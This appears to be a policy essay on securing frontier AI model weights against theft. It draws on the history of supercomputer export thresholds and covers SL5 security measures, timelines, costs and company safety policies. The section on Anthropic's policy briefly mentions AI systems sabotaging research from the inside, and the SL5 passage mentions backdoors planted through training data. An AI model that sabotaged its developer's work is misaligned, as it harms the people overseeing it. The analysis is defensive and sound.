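The harm from covering too many models depends on what the rule requires of developers. Under SB 53, a developer mostly has to publish documents and report incidents, so covering a model unnecessarily does little harm. Under China's draft, a company needs a license before it can deploy a restricted model for a foreign customer, so a mistake could lose it the sale. If crossing the threshold meant building state-grade security, a mistake could lead to years of unnecessary work.

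Planned compute can still justify early preparation. A company that has reserved enough chips for 10²⁶ operations can tell the government before training starts, limit who may copy the weights, and schedule independent tests of the finished model. If the tests show the model is no better than one anyone can download, the company can easily drop the extra protection.

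## Setting and revising the number, with supercomputer export controls as precedent

A fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ operations covers more models every year, so anyone who sets one also has to decide when to change it. The United States faced this problem with supercomputers, which, like a near-AGI model, had both military and commercial uses. From 1991 to 2006, it used a single performance rating to decide which computers American companies could sell to countries such as China and Russia without a license. Officials raised the limit almost a thousandfold in about ten years and then replaced the rating.

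### From a list of machines to one number

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, traces the controls to 1949, when the United States and its allies founded CoCom, a committee that coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Requiring approval became impractical once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first of them for export.

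Supercomputers were easier to control because only a few companies made them, mostly in the United States and Japan. In 1984 the two countries agreed to coordinate their sales. At first they controlled the ten or so fastest machines by name, much as China's draft AI rule would restrict the ten best models. They didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary.

In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold, defining a supercomputer as any computer rated at 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) or more. Buyers in many countries had to accept safeguards, which could include 24-hour surveillance of the machine and checks on what it was running.

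### How the rating worked

The rating was called composite theoretical performance (CTP). Officials could calculate it from a computer's specifications without running any software. They started with each computing element, usually the part of a processor that does arithmetic, and adjusted its speed for the length of the numbers it worked on:

theoretical performance = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bits ÷ 96)

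An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds, and one on 16-bit numbers as half. If the machine had several elements, officials added them up in order of speed, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Here TP is the theoretical performance of each element and C is a discount, because processors that share a job lose time exchanging data. If the elements shared memory, each one after the first counted for 75%. If they had separate memories but fast connections, the 2nd to the 32nd counted for 75% each, those up to the 64th for 60%, those up to the 256th for 45%, and the rest for 30%. A machine with 300 such elements, each rated at 1,000 MTOPS, would have a CTP of about 143,000 MTOPS, less than half the simple total.

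CTP was easy to calculate and applied to almost any design, but using it meant treating two machines with the same rating as equally useful for every purpose. Goodman and colleagues note that it omitted memory size, reliability, and the speed at which a computer exchanges data with other equipment. It also didn't account for whether a computer could guarantee an answer in time, which matters a great deal on a ship under missile attack.

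### The limits from 1991 to 2006

The 195 MTOPS limit soon caused trouble for makers of workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would agree only to 1,500, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) put into effect.

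The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) dropped the term "supercomputer" and divided countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, and anything up to 10,000 MTOPS to tier 2, which included South Korea and Poland. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had a lower limit for military users than for civilians. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

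| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Sales to tier 3 without a license |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Sales to tier 3 without a license |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 military (12,500 from August), 20,000 civilian | Sales to tier 3 without a license |
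| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | Sales to tier 3 without a license |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Sales to tier 3 without a license |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Sales to tier 3 without a license |
| December 2003 | 190,000 | The general control list |

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the 1999 limits, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives the next set. The 28,000 figure comes from *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), by GAO, Congress's auditors, and the 85,000 figure comes from the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002).

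The figure of 190,000 appears twice because the control list and its license exception had separate limits. A computer on the list could still qualify for the exception, which let companies sell it without an individual license. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised the exception's limit for tier 3 to 190,000 in March 2002. On the same day, another rule in the Federal Register (2002) raised the list's limit from 6,500 to 28,000. That limit reached 190,000 in December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

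Between 1991 and 2002 the limit doubled about once a year. By 2004 most new desktop computers had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1991 definition of a supercomputer.

A 1997 law made the number slower to revise. It required companies to notify the government before selling a computer above a certain rating to a tier 3 country, and it required the president to wait six months after reporting to Congress before raising that rating. With limits doubling every year, a number chosen at the start of the wait would be about 30% too low by the end. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

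### The Stanford test

Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to have a method they could explain and repeat for choosing the threshold. They argued that the controls made sense only if some important military work needed very powerful computers, some hostile countries could do that work, and governments could keep the computers from them. They derived a lower and an upper bound for the threshold from these conditions.

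The lower bound is the performance that a rival can get whatever the government does. It equals the performance of the most powerful computer that exporters can no longer control or the most powerful one that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. A computer is hard to control if it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade, and sold in large numbers through many dealers. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a computer became uncontrollable two years after it first went on sale.

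The upper bound comes from the military uses that need more computing than that. If the threshold is higher than what the least demanding important use needs, a rival can buy a computer for that use without a license. The researchers asked specialists for the least powerful computer that would do each job, because organizations often use much more powerful computers than they need. Engineers could design the F-22 fighter, for example, without a supercomputer.

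In mid-1995 the lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS. The researchers expected it to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. A group of research uses, including work on acoustic sensors and radar images, needed about 7,000 MTOPS or more, and a group of operational uses, such as detailed weather forecasting for military operations, needed about 10,000 or more.

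A threshold anywhere from about 5,000 to 7,000 therefore passed the test in 1995. Because a threshold of 5,000 would soon be out of date, 7,000 was the better choice: it would last through 1996 and give up control over very few additional military uses. When the lower bound is rising quickly, it makes sense to set the threshold near the top of the valid range. Goodman and colleagues also recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year.

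### When the bounds cross

As ordinary computers improve, the lower bound rises past the computing power needed for one military use after another. In 1997, the lower bound was expected to be 7,600 MTOPS. If the government had kept a threshold of 7,000 that year, American companies would have needed licenses for computers that a rival could easily get elsewhere, and the rival could still have done the sensor work. Raising the threshold to 10,000 would have been reasonable, because important uses remained above the new lower bound.

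No threshold works if no important use remains above the lower bound, because a threshold below that bound restricts computers that rivals can get anyway, and one above it protects nothing important. Nor does any threshold work if the fastest computers on the market are barely better than the uncontrollable ones. In either case, the government should drop the control or restrict something else, such as the manufacturing technology a rival needs to turn a design into a weapon.

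The bounds had already crossed for the controls' original purposes. Goodman and colleagues found that computers that governments could no longer control could do essentially all the basic computing for nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Many of the other research uses in their data needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. The case for controls now rested on newer uses, mostly in conventional weapons and military operations. In a 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer called the controls still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding uses that were extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

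The test is weak because it is based on the least computing power that will do a job and doesn't account for how much better a country could do the job with more. A country that can build a nuclear bomb without a faster computer, for example, may still build a better one with it. A 1998 Energy Department study concluded that powerful computers could still help China's nuclear program, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. It also found that India and Pakistan might make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had just collected data from their nuclear tests.

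### What the auditors found

The government adopted much of the Stanford reasoning in 1996. It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years and found a significant number of strategic uses at 10,000 MTOPS and above. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) examined the evidence and found problems with both bounds.

The Stanford researchers had offered no data to show that computers at the lower bound were uncontrollable. They argued that control would cost too much but didn't estimate the cost. They also suggested that a computer model becomes hard to track after anywhere from 200 to several thousand sales, a range too wide to show whether most models could be tracked. GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because American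 companies dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

That finding doesn't prove the Stanford estimate wrong, because Goodman and colleagues were mainly concerned about American computers reaching rivals through resale. Some did reach rivals, including 17 that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained illegally. But whether a machine is controllable depends partly on how much effort a government will make, so someone who wants fewer controls can always argue that the effort isn't worth it. An estimate of the effort required would have made that argument easier to check.

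For the upper bound, the Commerce and Defense Departments had asked the researchers to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, but the researchers covered only American uses because the government had too little information about other countries. The administration didn't assess the threat itself either. Officials also couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military users in tier 3, when the researchers considered computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable. The number of export licenses fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

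The evidence had not improved much by 2000. The law now required the president to report on every significant military use of computers below a proposed new limit. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known uses and did not explain how any of them would affect American security. The administration had chosen 28,000 MTOPS because it expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000, to be widely available early the next year. The limit of 190,000, which matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, reportedly had a similar origin.

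By this stage, officials were estimating only the lower bound and setting the limit at or just above it. This kept American companies happy and avoided restricting ordinary products. But a limit that follows the market can keep rising long after it has stopped protecting anything, because nobody is checking what lies above it.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

A deeper problem with the measure was that license officers applied it to one computer at a time, but engineers could connect many ordinary computers and divide a large job among them. According to GAO, engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for tier 3. One research center in India, a tier 3 country, had its own cluster. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

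Clusters were imperfect substitutes. Officials at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that building one was easier than running it. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Some problems are also hard to divide among machines because each part of the calculation constantly depends on results from the others. The controls could therefore slow a rival's work and make it more expensive, but they could not prevent the rival from obtaining that level of computing.

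MTOPS was also becoming less accurate for single machines, because it depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast data reached the processor. A 1997 meeting of government, industry and academic experts found that real performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two. In January 2001 Clinton said he favored ending the controls because there was no meaningful measure to base them on, but the 1997 law prevented him. The House rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

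### Adjusted peak performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the renamed export bureau, finally replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States had agreed on the change with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 40-country group that succeeded CoCom. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

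*R* is each processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. A vector processor performs the same calculation on a whole row of numbers at once, and the government considered machines of this kind much more valuable for national security work. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the first limit was 0.75 WT. The bureau chose that limit partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers.

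The new rule largely ended controls on clusters. Exporters must not add up the performance of processors connected only by a local network, but they must do so if the machine has hardware specially designed to make the processors work together.

For example, a 2006 cluster of 256 servers, each with two dual-core 2.4-gigahertz processors, has a peak speed of about 4.9 trillion 64-bit operations per second if each core does two per cycle. If special hardware connects the servers, the cluster rates about 1.5 WT after the 0.3 weight is applied, which is twice the limit. If an ordinary network connects them, the exporter rates each server separately at about 0.006 WT, less than a hundredth of the limit.

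AI chips get even stranger results. The table uses NVIDIA's published peak speeds, rounded, and a weight of 0.3.

| System | 64-bit operations per second | APP | Compared with the 2006 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 cluster with special connections | 4.9 trillion | 1.5 WT | 2 times |
| One NVIDIA H100 | 67 trillion | 20 WT | 27 times |
| One NVIDIA GB300 | 1.3 trillion | 0.4 WT | About half |

The GB300 is newer and much better for AI than the H100, but its APP is about 50 times lower. APP counts only 64-bit calculations, and NVIDIA gave the GB300 very little 64-bit hardware because AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip with no 64-bit hardware would have an APP of zero. The government designed APP for scientific work such as weapons simulation, and it became a poor guide once AI computing mattered more. A capability index for AI models could go out of date in the same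 way.

### The two bounds for model weights

For model weights, the lower bound is the best model the thief could use without stealing one, either an open-weight model or one built by companies in its own country. A government can estimate this bound from public tests, though a rival may also have secret models.

On Epoch's capability index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about eight points in early 2026, and the leading score was rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose the best closed model scores 162 and the best open one 154. A threshold stays above the lower bound for this long:

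useful life = (threshold − lower bound) ÷ yearly rise in the lower bound

If open models improve at the same pace as closed ones, a threshold of 158 would be out of date in about three and a half months, and one of 162 in about seven. A threshold of 168 would last a year, but it wouldn't cover any model for the first five months. The yearly review that Goodman and colleagues recommended would therefore be too slow.

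A government could instead set the threshold at a fixed margin, such as four points, above the best open-weight model's score. The number would then rise automatically as open-weight models improved, and old models would drop out of the rule, as they would under China's rank test.

The lower bound should also allow for the AI equivalent of clustering. Someone with an open-weight model can run many copies, let each work for longer, and choose the best answer. Extra computing of this kind raised GPT-5.5's score by three points, more than a third of the eight-point gap. Regulators should therefore test open models with plenty of computing power before deciding what a thief would gain.

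The upper bound is much harder to find. A radar program needs a certain amount of computing to finish in time, but there is no minimum score at which a model becomes useful to an economy. A better model does somewhat more work, somewhat more reliably, just as a faster computer might have helped China improve its nuclear weapons. Taking over most of an AI research team's work is the closest thing to a specific use with a minimum requirement. If researchers could establish roughly what score this takes, a government could set the threshold just below it.

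If open-weight models reached that level, the bounds would have crossed for automated research. Guarding a closed model of equal ability would no longer keep an automated researcher from anyone, though a better model might still be worth guarding to preserve its lead. A government that kept the old threshold would be making the same mistake as one that required supercomputer export licenses for 1997 workstations.

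### The difference between shipping a machine and copying a file

Export controls work when a company wants to make a sale, because it has to apply for a license and an official can refuse. Licensing doesn't address the theft of a closed model's weights, since the owner doesn't want to hand them over and a thief won't apply for a license. A threshold for theft therefore has to specify how well the owner should guard the weights. Weights are "controllable" if the company can build security, at a reasonable cost, that would stop the likely thief.

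The features that made a computer controllable are also a poor guide to weights, because weights can be copied. The laboratory in Russia that got 17 computers had only those 17, but someone who steals one set of weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. This is true even of a closed model that is in only a few data centers and has no dealers, and so looks easier to control than any supercomputer. Weights can also become uncontrollable in a day, if the developer publishes them or a thief posts them online, whereas computers became uncontrollable gradually as sales grew.

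A government can sometimes undo a bad hardware sale. In 1997 a Chinese military research institute obtained an American supercomputer without a license, and the machine was back in the United States before the end of the year. American officials also visited buyers to check where their computers were, although they had a backlog of about 700 visits by 2002 and couldn't always tell what a machine was doing. Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights, so it is reasonable to set the first number fairly low and to stop controlling models soon after the lower bound passes them.

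Controls are hard to loosen quickly when the number is in a statute, as Clinton found. A legislature could instead define the threshold's purpose and let an agency set the measure and the number. The number could expire after six months unless the agency published new evidence on both bounds, including an estimate of what particular rivals could do with a stolen model. This would also address the main failure GAO found, that officials kept revising the limit without working out what it still protected.

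## Turning a threshold into security requirements

A security team can't decide whether to prepare for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency just from hearing that its company's next model will be "near-AGI". The defenses needed against those two differ by years of work and probably billions of dollars. A hazard threshold would give the team at least some idea of who would want the model.

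The team can work out security requirements by asking who would want this model, what the country would lose if they got it, which security level would stop them, and how long that level takes to reach. Suppose the model can do most of an AI research team's work. China would gain the most from stealing it, and the theft could erase the owner's lead. A government might well make the model one of the few top-priority targets it can take on in a year, so the team should plan for SL5, which will take years to reach.

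Now suppose the model is excellent at office work but adds little to AI research. Open-weight models would probably match it in four to seven months, and rivals could copy some of its abilities by distillation. A state might still try to steal it in a routine operation, which points to SL4, but the model would be an odd target for a billion-dollar operation. People might call both models near-AGI, so a rule has to be based on the answers to the questions, not on the label.

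Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, reasons similarly. He thinks a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5 only if the project were so strategic that keeping out top-priority state operations was critical, according to the corrected version of AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The article originally reported him as saying that any such project would need SL5.

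### What SL5 would involve

The most detailed published answer comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security engineers from AI companies and government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft and concentrates on measures that companies have to plan years ahead. A primary use case is an AI company approaching fully automated AI research. The draft specifies what security teams should build, but leaves each company to decide which models need this protection and therefore when to build it.

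Under the draft, a company would develop its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in separate enclaves within that network, each in a single building and running only code the company had tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so even an intruder who got past every other defense couldn't quickly copy a large file.

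A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need six months at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 900 copies of the model each producing 35 tokens per second. That connection might be fast enough for a research group, but it would be too slow for a company with millions of customers.

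The buildings would follow American government standards for rooms that hold classified material. They would have no windows, interlocking doors that let people through one at a time, and shielding to keep radio signals in. The shielding is there because computers leak information through their power use and electromagnetic emissions. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) cites an attack that worked out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone.

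AI chips would have to protect the weights even from an attacker who controlled the rest of the computer. Current chips don't fully do this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist physical attack. Chipmakers have to add these protections before they finalize a design, so an AI company that wants them must ask years before it needs the chips.

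Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter the secure areas unescorted, and only in pairs. The company would vet them with a questionnaire modeled on the government's and recheck them every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a top intelligence agency. Government-style vetting would also be difficult, because by one count nearly half of the top AI researchers come originally from China.

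The draft requires companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks, such as training examples that plant a backdoor in the model, but it acknowledges that no existing method works reliably against a sophisticated attacker. A company could therefore follow the whole draft and still be open to sabotage.

### What it would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. This figure doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centers, and Anthropic and Amazon's ordinary data center at New Carlisle already costs $35 billion. In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said he didn't have a well-calibrated estimate.

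How much the security requirements would slow research is even less certain. Thiergart said in 2025 that separating teams as strictly as secret American programs usually do would reduce productivity prohibitively, and that government clearances take too long for the industry. Under the 2026 draft, researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, and would have to test and sign everything first. Safety research might slow more than other work, because much of it involves probing the newest model in unplanned ways.

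The draft limits this damage by allowing quick, experimental work on the wider secure network, outside the enclaves. Nevo also expects the strictest rules to affect only the small groups that work directly on the frontier models. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's figure of a 10% slowdown is plausible, but no company has yet worked this way and measured the slowdown.

### How long it would take

RAND's 2024 report suggested that some of the necessary measures could take five years, according to SecurityWeek. In 2025 Nevo thought the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states, and proposed a national sprint of two to three years. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. It wants companies to prepare early enough to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*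 says that, on the current path, AI research will probably become automated first.

Facilities that only run finished models could reach SL5 sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build SL5 facilities of this kind today with proven technology. They would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response.

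A facility like this could also house a model that turned out to be more valuable than its developer expected. But moving the weights there would protect them only from later theft, and a spy might already have copied them from the less secure site where the model was trained.

Estimates of companies' security levels have hardly changed in nearly three years. In February 2024, Ladish put most companies between SL2 and SL3, and Thiergart and the *Financial Times*' sources later gave similar estimates. Companies may have improved considerably within that range, and attackers may have improved too. But none of these people thought the leading companies had reached SL4.

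### The levels that companies attach to automated research

Automated AI research is the closest the companies' safety policies come to a general-capability threshold. Anthropic and Google both associate it with SL4 on RAND's scale, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't use. The framework's April 2025 version set two levels for AI that can improve itself, High and Critical, each with a security standard of the same name. Nevo complained in 2025 that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely.

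| Company | Research ability that counts | Security level | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and engineers, or AI progress doubles in pace because of automation | About SL4 | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Google | A model could do the work of any of its AI research teams at comparable cost | SL4 | A recommendation that Google expects to work only if all developers follow it |
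| OpenAI (High) | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer | OpenAI's own High standard | A company requirement |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A model can fully automate AI research | OpenAI's own Critical standard, not yet written in 2025 | A company requirement to halt development until the standard exists |

None of the three names SL5, although the task force drafted its standard mainly with automated research in mind. Anthropic says the right level depends on the strongest attackers outside a credible international safety agreement. If China were outside such an agreement and made the model a top priority, the same reasoning would lead to SL5.

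Anthropic has loosened its policy. In May 2025 it decided that its main security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from AI able to automate junior research work was mostly internal sabotage by the AI, not theft. A February 2026 revision made SL4 a recommendation for the industry and dropped the commitment to pause.

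That revision also removed a useful lower threshold. Anthropic had previously set a lower threshold for AI that could fully automate junior research work and a higher one for AI that greatly sped up progress. Two weeks before the revision, it reported that it was becoming hard to confidently rule out that its models had crossed the lower one. The current policy has a single threshold for automated research, though it says earlier and milder ones might be sensible.

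Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, can't make a strong case that the risks are contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. That promise probably has no effect now, because OpenAI's best models are so close to Anthropic's.

Google has moved the other way on some points. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the April 2026 version with raising security above SL2 for misuse risks, but criticizes it for relying on the company's own judgment. That version also added tracked capability levels, Google DeepMind's (2025) term for an additional kind of level in some risk areas.

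### Whether any model has crossed the line

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, the company had published an assessment saying that it didn't think Claude Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. Both statements can be true because, under the policy, a doubling in the pace of progress counts whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it.

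METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low. According to Zinner, Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of that report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

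A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so it couldn't have given an official a clear yes or no. By the time of the filing, though, Anthropic itself accepted that it had met the threshold. Anthropic recommends about SL4 security once the threshold is met, but outsiders put its actual security no higher than SL3. In the filing, the company says only that it is evaluating the implications. It updated its policy page on December 2 but still lists the July version as current.

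Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats, which could catch a spy sooner. These measures don't amount to SL4, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop work until it meets that standard.

### Working back from the target

If security takes longer to build than models take to improve, a company has to start while its models are still well short of the threshold. For a measure that doubles at a steady rate, the starting point is:

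starting level = target ÷ 2^(*L* ÷ *D*)

*L* is the number of months needed to build the security, and *D* is the number of months the measure takes to double. Suppose the target is a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. If *L* is 24 and *D* is six, the horizon will double four times during construction, so the company must start building the security when the horizon is 167 ÷ 16, or about 10 hours.

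METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, which moves the starting point much earlier.

| Time needed to build the security | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 6 months | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84 hours | 53 hours |
| 24 months | 10 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 36 months | 2.6 hours | 10 minutes |
| 60 months | 10 minutes | 6 seconds |

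Because the lead time is several years, a company has to act on a forecast rather than on a test of today's models. Nobody would start a multibillion-dollar security program because a model could do a task that takes a person six seconds. The last column assumes that the recent pace of progress held throughout, although progress was slower a few years ago.

The best recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. After about two more doublings, in July 2027, that length will reach a month. A company that needed 24 months to build its defenses should have started in July 2025. If it started now, it would finish in December 2028, about 17 months late.

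Even if noise in METR's data means that the true horizon is only 16 hours, the models would reach the target in December 2027, and the company would still be a year late. The target of one working month is also a guess at what it takes to automate research. If it takes a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the models would reach that level in August 2028, and the company would be about four months late.

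For a measure that rises in a straight line, the company subtracts from the target instead of dividing it. Epoch's capability index rises by about 14 points a year, so a company that needs 24 months of lead time should start 28 points below the target. With a target of 175, it should have started at 147, a little below GPT-5's score.

### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

Nobody can predict the arrival date exactly, so a company also has to decide how much spare time to allow. Moving the start forward by a month saves a month of exposure if the company would otherwise have been late, and wastes a month of spending if it would have been ready anyway. The two balance when:

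chance of being ready in time = cost of a month late ÷ (cost of a month late + cost of a month early)

Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, which was worth $120 billion over a year in the earlier example of a half-adopted near-AGI model. If an underprotected model has a 2% chance of being stolen each month, a month's delay in securing it costs the country $2.4 billion on average. A $30 billion facility that is ready but unused costs about $250 million a month at 10% interest. Given these two costs, the country should aim for a 91% chance of being ready in time.

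The company would choose differently. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and that those that spend heavily on security fall behind rivals that don't. If this company bore 5% of the loss, a month's delay would cost it $120 million, and it would accept a 32% chance of being ready. That is a reason for a government to set the requirement, even if the company's managers are sensible.

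The result changes again if working under SL5 slows research. If it slowed research by 10%, the country would lose a tenth of a month's lead for each month SL5 was in use before it was needed, worth $2 billion on the same assumptions. With the interest included, being early would cost nearly as much as being late, so the country should aim for only about a 52% chance of having the security ready in time.

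These inputs are guesses and leave out military losses, but they suggest that a country should build SL5 facilities early and wait to work under SL5 rules until the danger is close. Nevo and the task force recommend much the same approach, which they call creating the option of SL5. If everything were prepared and the switch took six months, a company would have to decide whether to switch once models reached 53 hours. At the current pace, models will reach that level in about six weeks, but no company has finished preparing.

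### Graded steps

With a single threshold at 167 hours, a company whose model reaches 166 hours would not have to meet any of the security requirements. Arnold proposes three tiers instead. Low-risk models would have almost no requirements, intermediate ones would need safety tests and secret weights, and the most dangerous would need government-audited data centers and staff with security clearances. His criteria for assigning models to tiers include autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, which are about as hard to measure as "near-AGI". The tiers would work better if they were based on a capability index or a test of research speed-up.

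Raising security requirements in steps reduces the harm from a measurement error, because a model that scores slightly too low ends up one step short instead of unprotected. Each step also shuts out more attackers. A company at SL4 may lose its weights to a top-priority state operation, but it should keep out most other attackers. However, steps give a developer more thresholds to dispute, and it may stop at a middle step while its models keep improving.

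Some of RAND's SL5 measures, such as secure chips and shielded buildings, take the longest to put in place, so a company may have to order them before it reaches SL4 rather than work through the levels in order. Restrictions on how researchers work can wait, because they take less time to introduce and cost more each month. A company could reserve the site and agree on chip designs as soon as forecasters expect automated research within the time needed to build. It could then tighten access to the weights when a model scores near the top of an index, and move them into an enclave when trials show a large speed-up in research.

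Security teams will soon have more precise instructions for each step. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, published the agenda of a July 2026 workshop, which lists a RAND standard for SL3 and the task force's work on SL5. NIST has also drafted its own guidance for AI data centers and took comments until September 25, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains that existing standards leave large gaps. Outside classified sites, they rarely require enough protection against leaking emissions, and ordinary network monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data that AI chips exchange.

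## Making AI companies a counterintelligence priority

A government's spies can sometimes see a foreign intelligence service choosing targets or deciding which employee to recruit, while a company can watch only its own network and staff. On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). It told American agencies to do more counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, on behalf of the AI industry. The memorandum came four months after Situational Awareness and was arguably the first official use of the general argument for guarding AI. In June 2026 President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11, which offers companies more practical help but defines less.

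### The general argument in official form

In NSM-25, Biden called AI "an era-defining technology" and wrote that American leadership in it would help national security agencies, unlock economic growth and prevent strategic surprise. He didn't mention AGI. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), an official said that frontier AI was "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". These claims are milder versions of the 2024 argument's premises about economic and military advantage. Biden also accepted the premise about staying ahead, since he said the purpose of protecting American AI from spies was "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities".

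Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) that some experts he had met expected AI to improve exponentially within the decade, while others expected it to plateau. He had to prepare for the whole range of outcomes. Better counterintelligence is a fairly safe choice under that uncertainty, because little is lost if models stop improving.

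In CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston argue that NSM-25 also supplied a missing reason for the October 2022 restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. At the time, the United States mainly cited the chips' use by China's military, especially for weapons of mass destruction. Some allies thought this an incomplete reason for reversing 25 years of trade policy. Allen and Goldston think the larger reason was the strategic importance of frontier AI, a reason the government had mostly not stated in public until NSM-25.

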